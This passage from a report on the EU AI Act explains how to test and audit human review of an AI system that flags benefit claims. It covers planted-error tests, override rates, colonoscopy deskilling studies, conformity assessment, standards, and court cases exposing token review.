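Before launch, a manager can easily check whether a caseworker's written authority works in practice by asking them to release a flagged payment and seeing whether the money goes out. The agency should also compare the effort needed to stop a payment with the effort needed to release it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they fear they cannot justify rejecting it. If stopping a payment takes one click and releasing it takes a page of reasons, the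 agency is encouraging wrongful stoppages. It could require reasons for both, and more detailed ones for stopping.

Incentives can work against the reviewer's task in other ways. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is supposed to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings. These duties conflict if correcting the ranking means inviting someone the system rates lower. The agency would create the same conflict if it asked caseworkers to protect claimants but judged them by the money they saved.

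Training should include examples of the system's errors, because people who have seen these errors in practice can get better at recognising them. The evidence for training is mixed, so the agency should test its caseworkers afterwards.

The agency could give caseworkers feedback by having a colleague reinvestigate a few released and stopped claims every month and send the results to the original caseworker. These should include claims in which the caseworker followed the flag, or caseworkers will learn only from their overrides. Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues also wanted to discuss cases with other reviewers, which would help caseworkers notice that they apply different standards.

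### Testing reviewers with planted errors

In ordinary work, the agency doesn't know which flags are wrong, so it can't calculate the catch rate. It can measure the rate by giving caseworkers files with known answers, including some with false flags. AESIA calls this a "forced error" mode. In one of its examples, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to notice the error and enter the right amount.

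AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in the live system could turn into a real one. That is a good reason not to plant false flags on current claims. But caseworkers who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual. The agency could reduce this effect by copying old claims into a replica of the normal queue that isn't connected to the payment system, and spreading the test over several weeks.

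Suppose caseworkers catch 60 of 100 planted false flags. The 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Required catch rate | 94.7% | 47.4% |
| Wrongful stoppages if caseworkers catch 60% | 3,800 | 380 |
| Range implied by the interval | About 2,900 to 4,700 | About 290 to 475 |
| Within the limit of 500? | No | Yes |

The result meets the limit in setting B but falls far short of it in setting A. It would not satisfy an agency that accepts the nine-to-one ratio, because the whole interval lies below about 71%, the catch rate at which setting B starts to do more good than harm. In a test of this size, caseworkers would have to catch all 100 to demonstrate the rate that setting A requires.

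The test also has to include correct flags, to show how many caseworkers reject. Errors should be about as common as in real work. In setting B, a test with 100 false flags would therefore need about 263 correct ones, and would take about 180 hours at 30 minutes a file. A higher proportion of errors would shorten the test but make caseworkers more alert than usual.

The interval assumes 100 independent results. If five caseworkers each review 20 of the false flags, one careless caseworker can lower the overall score, so the real uncertainty is greater. The results are also too imprecise to rank individuals, because the interval for someone who catches 12 out of 20 is 39% to 78%.

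The hardest part is choosing realistic errors. The agency can take them from successful appeals and random checks, but these sources leave out wrong flags that nobody has recognised, and caseworkers may do worse on those.

### Checklists and experiments

Testing reviewers with planted errors is a small experiment, and many organisations would prefer a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can answer such questions in an afternoon, but the agency could tick every item while its caseworkers catch only one wrong flag in ten.

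An experiment measures whether people detect errors and correct them. It needs staff who can design studies and interpret the results, which may not apply to another office or to the next version of the system. Langer and colleagues also note that some requirements have no agreed right answer. For example, testers can plant a wrong income figure, but they may disagree about which ranking of job applicants is unfair.

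They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But an organisation whose checklist looks perfect would then never run the experiment. It seems better to divide the questions by type, using a checklist to establish whether the stop button exists and who may press it, and a test for any claim about what people notice. To limit the cost, a provider could design the test files once, and each deployer could run them with its own staff.

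The organisation also needs to set the pass mark before testing. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

### How repeated exposure changes results

A test in the first week may not predict how people will work after a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose four groups of caseworkers decide similar claims in the same month:

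| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the system | 70% |
| Uses it for the first time | 78% |
| Has used it for six months | 73% |
| Used it for six months and has just lost it | 66% |

- The **immediate effect** is the difference between first use and no use, here +8 points.
- The **habituation effect** is the difference between long use and first use, here −5.
- The **global effect** is the sum of the two, +3.
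- The **skilling effect** compares people who have lost the system with people who never had it, here −4.

A one-day trial would measure the 8 points but miss the decline. The change over time also suggests what to do. If a system helps less over time, people may have started to follow it blindly or ignore it, and refresher training or showing advice on fewer cases might help. If it harms at first and helps later, people need practice with it before they handle real claims.

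Many trials randomly decide, for each case, whether to show the reviewer the AI system's advice. This can give misleading results, because someone who sees advice on half their cases adapts to it differently from someone who always sees it, and the exposure may also affect the cases they decide without it. Wang and Baiocchi instead assign people to always have the system, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times.

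The design needs at least two people for each time period, so a trial with five periods needs at least ten people. An agency with two caseworkers could not run it alone, but several agencies that use the same system could share a trial. A single agency can still repeat its planted-error test every few months, but it could not separate the effect of exposure from the effects of staff turnover or a change in the claims.

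### Interpreting the override rate

Between tests, most organisations track how often reviewers override the system. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did, which is enough to calculate the override rate. But a low rate can mean that the system is good or that reviewers aren't paying attention.

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 flags and override 50.

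| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 50 | 275 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 45 | 45 |
| Correct flags overridden | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 5 | 230 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 16% |

Both offices override 5% of flags, and in each office 90% of the overrides are right. An auditor who examined only the overrides would find the offices equally good. An auditor who also reinvestigated 50 of the 950 flags that caseworkers accepted in each office would expect to find about 12 wrong ones in the second office and probably none in the first.

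A change in the override rate is equally ambiguous. If overrides fall after an update, the model may have improved, or caseworkers may have heard that it had and stopped checking. The agency can use the planted-error test to tell which happened, since the test files stay equally difficult. It should not set a target for overrides, because caseworkers could meet one by rejecting flags at random, which would make the override rate even less informative.

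### Loss of skill

Reviewers can correct a system only as long as they can do the task themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

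The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but season or the reasons for referral could still have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change. A few months may also be too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They might instead have concentrated less on the days without AI, which would harm patients just as much but should be easier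 to reverse.

A later trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of such software, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
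|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results after the AI phase were almost the same as before it, with no loss of skill and no clear gain. The trial was prospective and larger than the Polish study, but it used different software and a different measure. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial makes a large and general loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a smaller one.

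Trainees may even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish study and the Norwegian trial, told Scientific American that more research was needed and that there was no established solution to deskilling.

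Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution, even though nobody has shown that it works. The benefits agency could have its caseworkers spend about 100 hours a year on 200 old claims with known outcomes and no flags. Comparing the results from year to year would probably reveal a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 65%, but it could easily miss one from 80% to 75%.

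## Judging whether the requirements are met

Most providers of systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act will be the first to judge whether their systems comply. Others may examine the systems later, using different evidence and asking different questions.

| Who judges | When | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Before supplying the system, and again after a substantial modification | Whether it meets the requirements |
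| Notified body | Before supply, for some biometric systems and many regulated products | The same, from outside |
| Deployer | Before first use, if Article 27 applies | How its own use could affect fundamental rights |
| Market surveillance authority | After supply | Whether the system complies and whether it presents a risk |
| Court | After a dispute | Whether a particular decision or harm was lawful |

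### Assessment before use

Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment, credit or benefits system carries out its own conformity assessment. It verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development and monitoring of the system match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, without having to show the evidence to anyone outside the organisation first.

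A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess whether systems meet the requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can currently involve one, as the European Union confirmed in its July amendment. The head-CT tool would follow the procedure in medical device law. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies already authorised under product laws may also assess AI systems under certain conditions.

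Self-assessment is quick, and the provider knows the system best. But the benefits agency, as both provider and deployer, would set the limit of 500 wrongful stoppages, measure its own performance and declare the result satisfactory, perhaps with no outside check until a claimant's lawyer examined it.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers that use CV-sorting software are exempt. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the result but does not have to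 wait for approval.

A useful assessment by the benefits agency would identify the claimants who could lose their homes after three weeks without money, and commit the agency to giving them a faster way to get payments restored. An assessment that only repeated the provider's general description of risks would add nothing.

### Authorities and courts

A market surveillance authority can demand documents and data, order corrections and take a system off the market. Under Article 82, it can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also request the documentation. Since the July amendment, they make these requests through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

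The AI Act does not itself give injured people a right to compensation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes companies disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. That directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool more than a benefits claimant who lost a month's income. The claimant would more likely appeal under benefits law or seek damages under the GDPR.

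### Where the standards stand

The presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard starts once the European Commission has reviewed the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. It holds only until there is evidence that the system does not conform.

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. By October 2026, one standard had reached the Official Journal (on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert). This standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management under Article 17, not the requirements for the system itself, although CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything".

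The other standards were still in development, including drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity listed by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The CEN draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October, according to its catalogue entry. It is meant mainly for organisations that supply systems or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. A deployer that buys its system may therefore find little in the draft about how many files a caseworker can review in a day.

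Comments on a draft standard may not change its first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary shortcut that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive response, with comments held over for the next version. If the committee uses this shortcut for the oversight draft, a serious objection from October could still be unanswered when providers start to rely on the standard.

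A non-governmental organisation had complained that private bodies were writing these standards without enough openness. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent.

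### What an assessor can use in the meantime

Without a harmonised standard for Articles 9 to 15, a provider has to show compliance directly with the text of the Act. AESIA's guide is meant to serve as a substitute until the standards are available, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

The guide lists 32 kinds of document that an organisation could produce for human oversight, such as interface manuals, a governance model and a description of how to interrupt the system. It recommends that deployers analyse how staff respond to deliberate errors, but the matching entry in the list covers only manuals that describe the function. The guide sets no pass mark either, so an assessor who uses the list should also ask for the test results.

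Punzi and colleagues offer a set of questions for hiring systems, based on Articles 9 to 15 and the required technical documentation. In their view, meeting the technical requirements is only a first level of conformity, and the rest depends on procedures suited to the sector, including employment and anti-discrimination law. If the supplier of a closed model won't disclose how it tested the model, the provider can still test the complete hiring system on its own files, but it should record what it could not find out.

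### Assessing the benefits agency

Suppose an assessor visits the agency, which has chosen setting B. The agency makes a claim about each of six subjects, and the assessor can check each claim.

| Subject | The agency's claim | Evidence that would support it | Sign that the claim is hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | At most 500 wrongful stoppages a year | A limit dated before testing, and a random sample of reinvestigated stoppages | The agency counts only successful appeals |
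| Data | The error rates hold for all claimants | Random checks in each main group | All the test cases come from past investigations |
| Autonomy bound | Only a caseworker can stop a payment | A failed attempt to stop one from the system's account | Payments stay on hold until someone responds |
| Transparency | Caseworkers and claimants understand a flag | Caseworkers can state how many flags are wrong, and letters give the facts of the case | Every letter gives the same reason |
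| Robustness | The model still makes about 950 wrong flags a year | Recent results by office and group, with a planned response to changes | One accuracy figure from old claims |
| Review | Caseworkers catch at least 47.4% of wrong flags | Planted-error results that also show how many correct flags they rejected | Training certificates and a low override rate |

The limit is a sensible starting point because the required catch rate depends on it. The assessor then has to confirm that all the evidence concerns the same threshold and model version.

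Talking to caseworkers is also worthwhile. If the instructions state that 28 of 100 flags are wrong but three caseworkers guess that almost none are, the agency has supplied the information without making sure that anyone learned it.

#### A complete file and a failed limit

Suppose the agency has all 32 documents on AESIA's list. Its caseworkers have been trained, the stop button works, and the log records a name, a time and a reason for every decision. Last year the caseworkers reviewed 3,450 flags, stopped 3,105 payments and released 345.

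The agency appears to have broken its limit. In setting B, the model correctly flags 2,500 invalid claims, so if caseworkers stopped 3,105 flagged payments, at least 605 of them were for valid claims. The agency exceeds its limit whenever it stops more than 3,000 flagged payments, which anyone can work out by subtraction using only the log and the test figures.

The agency might reply that invalid claims have become more common since the test, so that more of the flags are right. To settle this, the assessor reinvestigates 200 randomly chosen stoppages and finds that 44 of the claims were valid:

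1. 44 out of 200 is 22%.
2. 22% of 3,105 stoppages is about 683 wrongful stoppages.
3. The 95% interval runs from about 520 to 880, so the agency has very probably exceeded 500.

A sample of 50 with the same 22% would give an interval from about 400 to 1,090, too wide to settle the question. At two hours a file, the larger sample takes 400 hours. That is a lot of work for one agency, but the failure might not show in the file even if every document in it were accurate.

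### How courts and journalists exposed token review

Token review usually comes to light when someone demands details of what the reviewer did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications its reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The court treated the removals as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR and ordered Uber to explain them.

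The court ordered Ola to explain automated processes that included a fraud score and deductions from drivers' pay. Both companies had invoked trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to deny drivers an explanation.

After the rulings, Uber continued to say that people had made the decisions and stressed that the cases concerned only a few drivers. In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not fully complied with the order and imposed penalties of €584,000. Ola announced in 2024 that it was leaving the United Kingdom, where its drivers had brought the case.

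Citing leaked documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software compared diagnoses with a list of accepted treatments, and doctors could then sign off the rejections in batches.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described the software as simple sorting technology, not AI, that speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But patients could still receive a bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims in a proposed class action against the company but let others continue.

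A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a tool that predicts how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool to override doctors, and that about 90% of appealed coverage denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and that coverage decisions follow the official criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims proceed. Neither US ruling decided whether the reviews were adequate.

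The 90% figure does not give the error rate for all denials, because by the plaintiffs' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients may have the strongest cases. An insurer or benefits agency also cannot treat a small number of appeals as proof that its other decisions were right.

Review time is stronger evidence, but mainly when it is very short. Nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short shows that no real review took place. A long time is less conclusive, because a caseworker may keep a file open for twenty minutes while working on something else.

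### When something goes wrong

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and make sure the input data it controls suit the purpose. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must also tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them.

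Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after learning of the incident:

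- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

It can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

This procedure suits events that someone notices, such as a patient's death after a missed bleed, but works less well for harm spread over many files. The agency's 683 wrongful stoppages exceed its own limit, but each may look like an ordinary mistake, and it is unclear whether together they would count as a serious incident. They probably would if the model had singled out people of one nationality, but someone would have to compare the groups to find that out. The number of reported incidents may therefore be low only because nobody checked for this kind of harm.

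#### Who takes the blame

When an investigation begins, the name in the log is usually the caseworker's, and the caseworker may be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation. In her account, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the company behind it.

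A fatal accident in Arizona shows how hard it can be to apportion blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, that the software had failed to identify the woman correctly, and that Uber had inadequate safety procedures and did not supervise its drivers well enough. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

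The driver had a duty to watch the road and so bears some fault. But Uber had given one person the monotonous job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and inattention is a predictable result of such a job.

The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so the agency cannot pass them on to a caseworker. Disciplinary rules, professional liability and criminal law may still apply to individuals, particularly doctors. Before blaming a caseworker for a wrongly stopped payment, the agency should check whether that person had the missing payroll record, enough time to read it and the power to release the payment. If the caseworker lacked any of these, the agency may have breached its duties towards overseers under Article 26.

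### Documents or measured results

Authorities will have to decide how much weight to give to documents and how much to measured results. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can see that someone was assigned and trained to oversee a system, but that procedure is "a poor proxy" for the ability to override it. This criticism of documents is fair, but it is too pessimistic about measurement, because planting errors shows whether overseers can override the system, though such tests take resources.

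#### Cost and small firms

Checking documents is quick, but the planted-error test takes about 180 hours, roughly a tenth of the time caseworkers spend on flags in setting B each year. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after an update or change of staff. They also warn that small businesses without a compliance department may give up on AI because they can't tell what would count as compliant.

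The July amendment lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified form of quality management, which only the smallest firms could do before. This reduces their paperwork but doesn't make measurement easier. An employer that screens 40 applications a year with a tool that gets 4 of them wrong has too few errors to measure reliably how often its reviewers catch them. If the provider pooled results from 50 such employers, it would have 2,000 applications and 200 errors. It could then tell each employer how often reviewers usually catch errors, but not how often that employer's own reviewers do.

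#### Comparability

Documents that follow the same list are easy to compare, but comparing measured results can be misleading. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. They would catch 60% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, and 80% in a test where five-sixths of the errors are obvious. If two agencies used these different tests, an authority comparing their catch rates would see a 20-point difference even if their reviewers were equally good.

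Monitoring after release may vary just as much. The July amendment dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt monitoring to their own systems but makes the results harder to compare.

#### Gaming

Organisations can manipulate both kinds of evidence. They can copy a governance document from another company, or choose easy errors or their best staff for a test. A test is harder to manipulate when an outsider selects the files. A market surveillance authority could keep a set of claims with known answers, replace part of it every year and use it at all agencies that pay the same benefit. Keeping the claims secret would take constant effort, because caseworkers who have taken the test can describe it to colleagues.

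#### Paying for failure

Bauer's alternative is a contract in which the provider promises to pay if human oversight fails. The payment has to be larger than the loss because customers can't prove every failure. If each failure costs the customer €1,000 and the customer can prove half of the failures, the provider must promise at least €2,000 per proven failure to cover the customer's losses on average. A court that allows compensation only for the actual loss would reduce this to €1,000, which would cover only half of the customer's losses on average. The provider also has to be able to afford the payments.

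Under such a contract, a provider with poor oversight would lose money even without an inspection. But Bauer's results come from a model with calibrated assumptions, and he knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest on which larger payments would depend. The contract also protects those who signed it, so if a supplier paid the benefits agency €2,000 for each proven failure, a claimant who had lost a flat would receive nothing unless the contract or the law provided for it.

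For the benefits agency, reinvestigating a random sample of stoppages is the best of these options, because it measures the harm the limit concerns and caseworkers cannot prepare for it. The agency still needs documents to assess events too rare to sample, such as an emergency shutdown, and to find out why a result was bad. A small agency could start by subtracting the number of correct flags it expects from the number of payments it stopped, which is free.
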